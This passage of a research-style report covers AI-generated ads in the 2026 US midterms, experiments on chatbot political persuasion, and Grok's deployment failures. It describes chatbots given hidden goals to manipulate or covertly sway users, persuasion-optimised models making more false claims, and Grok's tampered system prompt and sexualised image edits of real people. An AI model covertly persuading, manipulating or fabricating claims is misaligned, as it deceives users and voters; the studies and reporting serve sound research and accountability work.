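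After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported a higher total and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reported that total political ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, so spending on the identified AI ads was less than 3% of the total.

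### What the ads showed

Many of the ads tried to discredit opponents by association. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), found that Republican advertisers used AI to place opponents beside figures such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Republicans also did this to one another, as in an ad in the race for governor of Maine that showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), an explainer from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a harsher example, in which Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate, laughs at cards bearing the slogan "Death to America" and a call to celebrate the 9/11 attacks.

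In Massachusetts, the Republican Brian Shortsleeve's campaign for governor made a radio ad in which a copy of Governor Maura Healey's voice said things she had never said. NBC News' *AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns, sparking big worries* reports that the ad had no explicit AI disclaimer, only a caption presenting it as what Healey's radio ads would sound like. The technique is much the same as Kramer's, but Shortsleeve's campaign acknowledged the ad as its own from the start and wasn't trying to keep anyone from voting.

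The most controversial ad came from Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas. It showed a realistic AI version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue about God and gender. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. Walker (2026), in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, reports more precisely that the ad combined things Talarico had really said, removed some of their context and changed some of the wording. Talarico responded that he had tried to outlaw such deepfakes "because they are misleading" and accused his opponents of lying about him.

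Walker's description makes the ad harder to judge than a pure invention, because a fact-checker could trace most of its ideas to something Talarico had said. Attack ads have always quoted opponents selectively, but a selective quotation still uses the opponent's own words. This ad showed Talarico saying sentences he had not said in that form, with gestures and a crayon that someone else had chosen. In that sense it is deceptive even if every opinion in it is his. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to rely on the real quotes.

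Talarico was a frequent target. Months earlier, PolitiFact had examined six videos with AI-generated content from an outside group, Citizens for Sanity, including one in which a lifelike Talarico said someone had helped him "reckon with my whiteness". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that during the Republican primary, Senator John Cornyn posted a fake video of his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog" without disclosing that it was AI. Cornyn later lost the nomination to Paxton.

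Republicans told Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than ordinary ones. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) also reports that the party's Senate campaign committee had made more than half a dozen AI ads attacking Democrats by April, including one styled as a video game. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, suggested to Rogelberg that Republicans moved faster because their voters were less hostile to the technology. Republican consultants were also somewhat more accepting of AI ads. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that 68% of them thought it ethical to make a whole ad with AI and disclose it, against 56% of Democratic consultants. Without disclosure, the figures fell to 20% and 11%.

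### Hidden forgers and named sponsors

Who can be held to account depends on whether fabricated media is used openly. After the Slovak recording, people could pursue only the platforms that carried it and, in principle, the company whose software produced it. The Paxton ad was clearly the candidate's decision, so voters can punish him and journalists can question him. The developer of the video model matters less here, but it still chose whether its product would generate a real politician on request. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, found in its tests that chatbots have also produced images based on familiar election conspiracies.

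OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, reports that the state is investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican congressional primary, broke a disclosure law with a flurry of AI videos on social media. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to examine an ad for a Republican candidate for governor that allegedly lacked the required label, and the candidate replied that it was satire. That defence will probably come up often, because many states treat clearly satirical material more leniently. The makers of a crayon-and-Bible video, for example, could plausibly claim to be joking.

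US law generally forbids broadcast stations to censor a candidate's own ads, however misleading, but stations may refuse ads from outside groups, so a station that ran a group's deepfake had usually chosen to do so. Outside groups can be the main advertisers, as in the Texas Senate race, where they paid for about 77% of the advertising between 28 September and 11 October.

Foreign fakes are a separate problem, and they don't always need AI. In October 2024, a video appeared to show someone destroying ballots for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania. It seems to have been staged without AI. Local election officials quickly exposed it as fake, and US intelligence agencies attributed it to Russian operatives within a day or so. That response may now be harder to repeat. Before the midterms, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described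 weakening cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies. Voters cannot hold a foreign intelligence service to account in an election, so somebody has to tell them who is behind such a video.

### Did the ads change any votes?

*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) is NPR's post-election assessment, and the election results do not suggest that the ads had a large effect. Republicans ran most of the AI ads and suffered heavy losses up and down the ballot. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won his Senate seat, even though the Democratic side accounted for only 27% of the ad spending in his race over one two-week period.

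A sponsor's defeat is weak evidence that its ad failed. Parties lose elections for many reasons, and Paxton might have lost by more without the ad, or by less. Campaigns also spend most where a race is close or they are in trouble, so even an effective ad could appear mainly in races that its sponsor lost. Comparing places that saw many AI ads with places that saw few would not solve the problem, because those places already differed before the ads ran. Public records can't link viewing to voting either, because ballots are secret and no public record shows which voters saw which video.

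An experiment avoids most of these problems by deciding at random who sees the ad. But one ad probably has only a small effect on votes, and detecting a small effect takes a great many people. Suppose an ad changes one vote in a hundred in an evenly split race. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers who simply compared the votes of two groups would need about 39,000 people in each. Asking people beforehand how they intend to vote would reduce the number, but the study would still be large. A one-point shift can decide a close election, even though most studies are too small to detect it.

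Campaigns may know more than they publish. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* notes that outsiders understood the Trump campaign's 2016 use of data only in retrospect, and that the most important uses of AI in 2026 may not become known until 2027 or later. The radio version of NPR's assessment, *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), adds that AI companies gathered data during this cycle that will help aim future ads at very specific audiences. Compared with such targeting, showing one video to everyone in Texas may be the least effective way to use the technology.

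### Experiments on deepfakes and labels

Researchers have had more success measuring effects on opinions than on votes. In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2021), Dobber, Metoui and colleagues showed some of their 278 Dutch participants a doctored clip in which a Christian Democrat politician seemed to joke about the crucifixion. People who saw it thought less of him, but not of his party. In a much larger American study, *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger presented an invented scandal about a senator as video, audio or text. The video fooled people about as often as the other versions did. These results suggest that a deepfake can damage the person it shows, but perhaps no more than the same lie in audio or text would. Both studies measured reactions soon after viewing,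 so neither shows whether any effect would last until people voted weeks later.

Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that a video of a public figure doing something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings about that person even when they recognise the video as synthetic. If O'Connor is right, a "made with AI" label would correct viewers' beliefs about the video but not remove all the harm. Other experts worry more that people will dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

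AI labels on political ads affect opinion mainly by making people distrust the message or its sender. Scott Brennen's team at New York University tested the labels before the 2024 election and found that they hurt the candidates who used generative AI, as Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) reported. A later study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants put AI disclaimers on a mixture of real and fake videos. Viewers became more distrustful of a labelled message even when the video contained no AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The association has an interest in this finding because its members make political ads and would rather not label them, but the result is consistent with the university study.

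In a survey by the same foundation, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% objected to a campaign cloning even its own candidate's voice. Because labeling an ad invites this disapproval and an unlabeled fabrication may go unnoticed, campaigns have a good reason not to disclose the fabrication wherever the law allows it. Labels also do little to help viewers tell fabricated footage from genuine footage, because viewers distrust genuine footage too when it is labeled.

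## Can a chatbot change what people believe and do?

Unlike a campaign ad, which gives every viewer the same message, a chatbot can answer the objection a voter has just typed. In most experiments on chatbot persuasion, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, have a short typed conversation, and then rate the statement again. A control group discusses a neutral topic or has no conversation, and the difference between the two groups is the persuasive effect.

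Measured this way, chatbots are very persuasive. But nearly all the evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to talk to a chatbot, and a large field experiment on everyday use found an effect about a tenth as large.

### The effect of a single conversation

The largest of these projects is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in December. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by about 7 points, while a conversation with the same model moved people by about 10. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and between 36% and 42% of their effect remained a month later.

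Two American studies did not find this advantage. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A three-point gap is easy to miss without a very large sample, so their results may not conflict with the earlier finding.

Lin and colleagues tried the same approach on real candidates, in experiments that *Nature* published at the same time. About two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of ads tested in earlier elections. The pro-Trump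 version moved likely Harris voters by only 1.5 points. In experiments with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

The American figures may be lower because voters already knew so much about the candidates. Americans had been arguing about Trump for nine years, while Mark Carney, one of the two candidates in the Canadian test, had led his party for less than two months when Canada voted. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants also knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, so a warning is evidently not enough to prevent the effect.

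Comparing a chatbot in one study with an ad in another is risky, because the participants and questions differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested both in the same experiment. A video ad of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with four chatbots raised it by 20 points on average. In a second comparison, on the minimum wage, the survey showed a blank page instead of the video, so the team used the ad's effect from an earlier study.

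In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words, which would take four or five minutes to read aloud, while the ad was a one-minute video. The chatbots' larger effect is therefore unsurprising. A campaign would still have to find voters willing to read that much, but the result shows what it could gain if it found them.

Chen and colleagues then tested a newer set of models on 6,157 people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 18.7 points, OpenAI's GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error on these averages overlap, but Claude came first and Grok last on both issues. All four companies have since released newer models, so the ranking is mainly evidence that models of similar general ability can differ in persuasiveness.

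Human experts do not seem to be more persuasive than AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. The newsletter Import AI (2026) highlights a test in which AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children. Typed conversation favors AI, though, because canvassers can't use their voice or presence and can't type as fast as a language model.

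### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. In the *Science* experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size but with different post-training, were 3.5 points apart, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

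Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a separate "reward model" to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the persuasive effect of the open-weight models by 2.3 points on average, but that of the commercial ones by only about 0.6. The effect of the smallest model tested, a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive system.

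The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots outside the reach of any developer's safeguards. This is plausible, but their demonstration relied on OpenAI. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained through OpenAI's service, so GPT-4o chose every reply the small model sent. A propagandist who wanted to avoid all supervision would need to build the reward model from an open-weight model too, and would need tens of thousands of conversations to train it. Both are possible, but the experiment did not show that someone could build such a chatbot with only a laptop.

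Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The team gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others using details such as age, gender and party. Personalization added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one. An earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), found no statistically detectable advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader. These studies tested tailored messages but not the choice of audience, which is a large part of what political campaigns use personal data for. A campaign might gain a lot from knowing which voters are undecided, even if it then gives all of them the same argument.

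Making many factual claims worked best in the *Science* experiments. The team tried eight instructions, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. An instruction to provide facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while some of the psychological techniques did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that their chatbot was much less persuasive when they stopped it from using facts.

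Chen and colleagues, however, used the same information instruction in their first experiment and found no overall benefit. In their second, it appeared to help Claude slightly but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11. They suspect the instruction works differently on different models. They also point out that forbidding a chatbot to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general, in which case Lin's test would exaggerate the importance of facts.

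The researchers had another model rate the transcripts. Explicit sources and numbers had no significant association with changes of opinion, but suggestions to do something, such as calling a state representative, were strongly associated with them. The changes of opinion may have led to the suggestions rather than the other way around, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the other person has started to agree.

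### More claims, and more false ones

A chatbot that makes many factual claims also makes more false ones. Across all the *Science* experiments, about 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings largely agreed with those of professionals. The most persuasive setups were less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%.

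Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Such a chatbot made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average setup made 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. That works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average setup.

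The false claims may not be what persuades people. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, suspects that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up, which would make the falsehoods a by-product. When the team told one large model to use fabricated information, the model became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test of whether false claims help, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

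Developers can sometimes make a model more accurate without making it much less persuasive. One of the team's other training methods, which had models imitate successful conversations from an earlier experiment, raised the accuracy of their claims by about 5 points and left persuasion roughly unchanged. But a developer who trains only for persuasion has no reason to expect the model to stay accurate.

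In the *Nature* experiments, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, compares this with the repeated finding that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information. The models learned from human writing, so they may have picked up the imbalance there. A campaign worker who asked for honest arguments could spread falsehoods without intending to, and voters would have no easy way to tell.

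### From opinions to actions

People's survey answers often don't match what they do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked participants to sign a real petition after talking with a chatbot about a cause such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step. The two experiments involved 14,779 British adults.

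In the first experiment, people who discussed the petition with the chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who chatted about something neutral. In the second, which used different persuasion strategies, the difference was 19.7 points. The chatbots also raised donations slightly. In the first experiment, participants gave about 8 pence more of a small bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

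More surprisingly, the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The instruction to provide information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

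These correlations compare methods rather than people, so they do not show that the individuals who changed their minds then failed to sign. With only fifteen data points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is also compatible with a true one anywhere between roughly −0.5 and 0.5. The eight strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which leaves little variation for anything to correlate with. It is fair to say there is no evidence of a correlation, but too strong to say that opinion and action are unrelated.

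The breakdown by prior opinion is more informative, although the team did not plan it in advance. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but they gained signatures mainly among people who did. They prompted these supporters to act more than they persuaded them. Someone running an influence operation might care more about this than about persuasion, because a campaign that changes no minds could still collect signatures or raise money. A survey of opinions would not detect that effect.

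Signing a petition takes a minute, and the study's paid participants could do it straight after the conversation. Some may have signed partly because they felt the researchers wanted them to, although the control group had the same opportunity. Voting takes more effort and usually happens days or weeks after any particular conversation, and nobody has yet shown an effect of this size on something that demanding.

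### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

The experiments so far concern persuasion in general, and much of what the chatbots did was open and reasonably accurate. In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues tried to isolate manipulation. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting people to favour a risky investment fund, and told it either to use the eight manipulative cues described earlier or to pursue the goal without deceiving people or inventing misinformation. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a model. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements.

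Gemini used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to, and in 8.8% when it was not. These rates cover only the public policy conversations, where the team had checked its automated grader. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on an out-group.

Using more than three times as many manipulative cues did not make the chatbot proportionately more successful. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed more beliefs than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Instructing the chatbot to manipulate did strengthen more people's existing preferences about investments and reverse more people's preferences about supplements. People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to sow doubt were associated with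 more belief change. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

DeepMind concludes that companies need to measure attempts at manipulation separately from their success. The study supports this, but it did not compare manipulation with honest persuasion. Both versions of Gemini were pursuing a goal they had been instructed to hide from the user. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, and by that definition both versions were manipulating people, though one used cruder methods. The similar results may mean only that appeals to guilt and fear add little when a chatbot is already arguing for a concealed purpose.

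Results also varied by subject and country. The chatbot was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. The cards in the health test looked like reviews from ordinary users, which may have made them unusually convincing. Indian participants differed from British and American ones in nearly every comparison, sometimes responding more to the chatbot and sometimes less. A safety test on one topic in one country therefore doesn't reliably predict results for other topics or countries. The team invented the funds and supplements for ethical reasons, so the results don't show how people would have behaved with their own savings or a real illness.

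### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that the conversation took place. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly couldn't guarantee that. It could change the hidden instructions of a popular chatbot, a possibility that seemed more real after Grok began bringing up South African politics in unrelated conversations in 2025. But most people use chatbots for work, recipes and travel plans, and they would notice one that kept changing the subject to politics.

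Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by building their own assistant. It looked and worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and file uploads, and ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2. Registered voters from three American states used it for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

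For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued with the first group about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It opposed each person's existing view in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation and only when the topic fitted naturally. The second and third groups used an ordinary version of the assistant. At the end, the third group also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, much like those in the survey experiments.

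The team reports the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. For the overt conversation, 0.36 standard deviations is about half a point on a five-point scale.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert mentions | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
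| Median length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade", in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and for the hypothetical vote it is indistinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys showed no sign of opinions drifting further over time. The overt conversation, with people from the same pool and on the same issue, gave about the same kind of result as earlier survey experiments, so the small covert effect can't be due to unusually stubborn participants.

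One reason for the difference is that the topic rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw a mention, even though the researchers tried to create more openings. After five weeks, when only a third had seen a mention, they added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen.

But users who never encountered a covert mention explain only part of the gap. If those who did had been swayed as much as people in the overt conversation, the average effect would have been 60% of 0.36, or about 0.22. The actual effect was less than a sixth of that, so the mentions must also have been much weaker. The team estimated the effect at 0.068 for people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side and completed the final survey. By that estimate, limited reach cut the effect roughly in half, and the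 weakness of the mentions reduced it by a further factor of about five.

A couple of sentences about basic income in a conversation about household bills make a weaker argument than a whole conversation on the subject. The assistant also tended to argue weakly against the policy, often acknowledging its benefits first. Velez and colleagues found no sign that repetition made up for this. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion encountered more than twice as many persuasive mentions as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more.

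Timing probably explains some of the difference too. The researchers measured the overt effect within minutes, whereas a covert mention might have been weeks old by the final survey. They planned a follow-up to measure how long the overt effect lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. In the British experiments, roughly 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the same were true here, the overt effect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, which is twice the covert effect on people the assistant reached, rather than five times. This comparison is rough because the countries and issues differ. Still, among people who had a natural opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the team estimated an effect of 0.14 on those the assistant reached, which also suggests that the effect of a mention was stronger at first and then faded.

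A smaller test within the same project is more worrying. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It secretly favoured social media with some people and gave others a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The slant was hidden, as in the main experiment, but here the topic was certain to come up. Secrecy may therefore be less of an obstacle than getting people to talk about the subject, and a company could avoid that obstacle by slanting its answers only when users asked about the topic.

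### What carries over to real use

Survey experiments can show how far a chatbot moves people who are already talking to it. They are a reasonable guide to what happens when a voter asks a biased chatbot about a candidate, but they cannot show how often that happens. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and only about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. These shares are tiny, but for a product with millions of users they can still represent many people.

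The field experiment comes much closer to everyday use, but it covers only one issue. The team chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it is easy to bring up when someone mentions jobs or money. They expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects. That is reasonable for abortion, which comes up in only 0.04% of conversations on their platform, but less clearly so for a little-known candidate in the last weeks of a campaign. Voters also have few fixed opinions about such a candidate, and they may well ask a chatbot directly. The Canadian and Polish results suggest that the chatbot's answer could matter.

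Other features of the study could have made the effect larger or smaller. The researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, which gave the assistant more opportunities to influence them than it would normally have. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. They were an unusual group, since fewer than one in a thousand of those invited enrolled. The team relied on a short written instruction, whereas a company could train a model to be persuasive, as the *Science* experiments did. A company could also slant the model's answers on many subjects at once, although outsiders who regularly asked the chatbot the same questions would be more likely to notice that.

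Velez and colleagues argue that a company would also lose customers if it used covert persuasion. Users in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. The payments may have kept users from leaving, so the experiment can't show how many real customers would have switched to a competitor.

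Neither design fits the MEK network's impersonation of a real activist to his own contacts. Those contacts had not signed up for a survey, but they were interested in politics and willing to discuss it, so the chatbot did not have to wait for a chance to bring it up. They also had more reason to trust the speaker than the paid participants did. The effect of such impersonation could be closer to the effect of the overt conversation than to that of the covert mentions, but researchers are unlikely to run that experiment for ethical reasons.

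## What harm has come from companies' own choices in deployment?

In the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, a hidden instruction made a chatbot argue about basic income. On 14 May 2025, someone gave a similar hidden instruction to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are the victims of a campaign of extermination. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

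No user had tricked Grok into this. Users played a larger part when Grok produced sexualised images of real people and when teenagers became attached to companion chatbots, but those harms also depended a great deal on how the companies had set up their products.

### A change to Grok's instructions

A system prompt consists of written instructions that the deployer places before every conversation. The model reads them together with the user's message, and users normally don't see them. Retraining a model takes time and computing power, but anyone with access to the system prompt can change the chatbot's behaviour for all its users within minutes by editing a few sentences.

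In a statement that Gizmodo quotes, xAI said someone had edited Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company called this an "unauthorized modification" that broke its policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change, admitted that someone had bypassed its review process and promised further checks. xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts, but Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

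This explanation is plausible, but it is a weak defence because it means a single employee could change what a widely read chatbot said without a colleague's approval. xAI already had reason to know this. It had blamed an unauthorised change for a similar incident in February, when Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (The Decoder, 2025). Software companies routinely block changes to important code until a second person has approved them, and xAI could have applied that rule to the prompt in February with almost no effort.

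A second approval might not have been enough. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI added an instruction, since removed, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. If Hall is right, a reviewer can't reliably predict the effect of a new instruction by reading it, so the company has to test it. A few dozen ordinary questions about baseball or the weather would have exposed the May change before any user saw it.

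Nobody has shown that the May episode changed anyone's opinion of South Africa. The replies were so out of place that users noticed them almost at once. An instruction that applied only when people asked about South Africa would have been much harder to notice. Judging by Velez and colleagues' social media test, it would perhaps also have been more persuasive.

### Grok's image editor

On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs. A user could ask Grok's public account in plain language to change a picture of someone else, and the account would post the result publicly whether or not that person agreed. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that Grok typically refused to generate nudity but agreed to show people in photographs in revealing clothes. Users soon asked it to do this to pictures of women and children.

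Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. They also reported estimates by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse. A third analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), appeared on 5 January, while the images were still spreading.

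| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, sorted by two AI models, with manual checks on a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, which implies 1.8 million over nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000, from about 4.6 million images made between 29 December and early January | About 65% were sexualised, which implies 3 million; 101 images in the sample were sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 |
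| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests | 53% contained people in minimal clothing, mostly women; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

In each of the analyses, sexualised pictures made up a very large share of what Grok posted. The Center's figure of three million is not the number of people harmed, because its definition covered anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include Musk's own bikini picture. It is also impossible to tell from a picture whether the person in it had agreed.

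The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and a classifier or reviewer can also misjudge someone's age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats an estimate as a minimum and a judgment about appearance as a legal finding. Even the low end of the range is appalling for a mainstream product in less than two weeks.

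### How X responded

X knew about the problem within days. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's Safety account warned at the start of January that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as people who uploaded it, and that X later gave the BBC this statement when asked about the images. On 5 January, a woman publicly demanded that Grok delete a sexualised picture of her. The feature stayed open to everyone for several more days.

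On 8 January (9 January in some accounts), X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it stopped everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok's X account to put real people into revealing clothing. Grok then stopped responding to most requests for bikinis but still put people into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that people could still make sexual content in private.

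In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated material still on the Grok platform. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The usual excuse that the software could not have detected the lack of consent does not apply in those cases.

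X said in its defence that users who break the law are responsible for what they do, and that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Users are responsible for what they do, and many of these users plainly meant to humiliate someone. But xAI made Grok and owned X, so one corporate group was developer, deployer and platform, and it could have stopped the misuse without anyone else's help. Unlike a propagandist's secret use of a company's model, the requests were public, and the company's own account published the results.

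The obvious precaution was the rule X adopted on 14 January. Grok already blocked most nudity, so the company could filter images to some extent but had set the limit in the wrong place. An even simpler rule would have let people edit only photographs they had posted themselves. Someone could have evaded it by saving a stranger's picture and reposting it, but that would have taken more effort than replying to the original. Either rule would also have blocked some harmless jokes, but that seems a minor loss.

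It is harder to establish what the company knew before the launch. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle finds that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports, and that in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Vergnolle concludes that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

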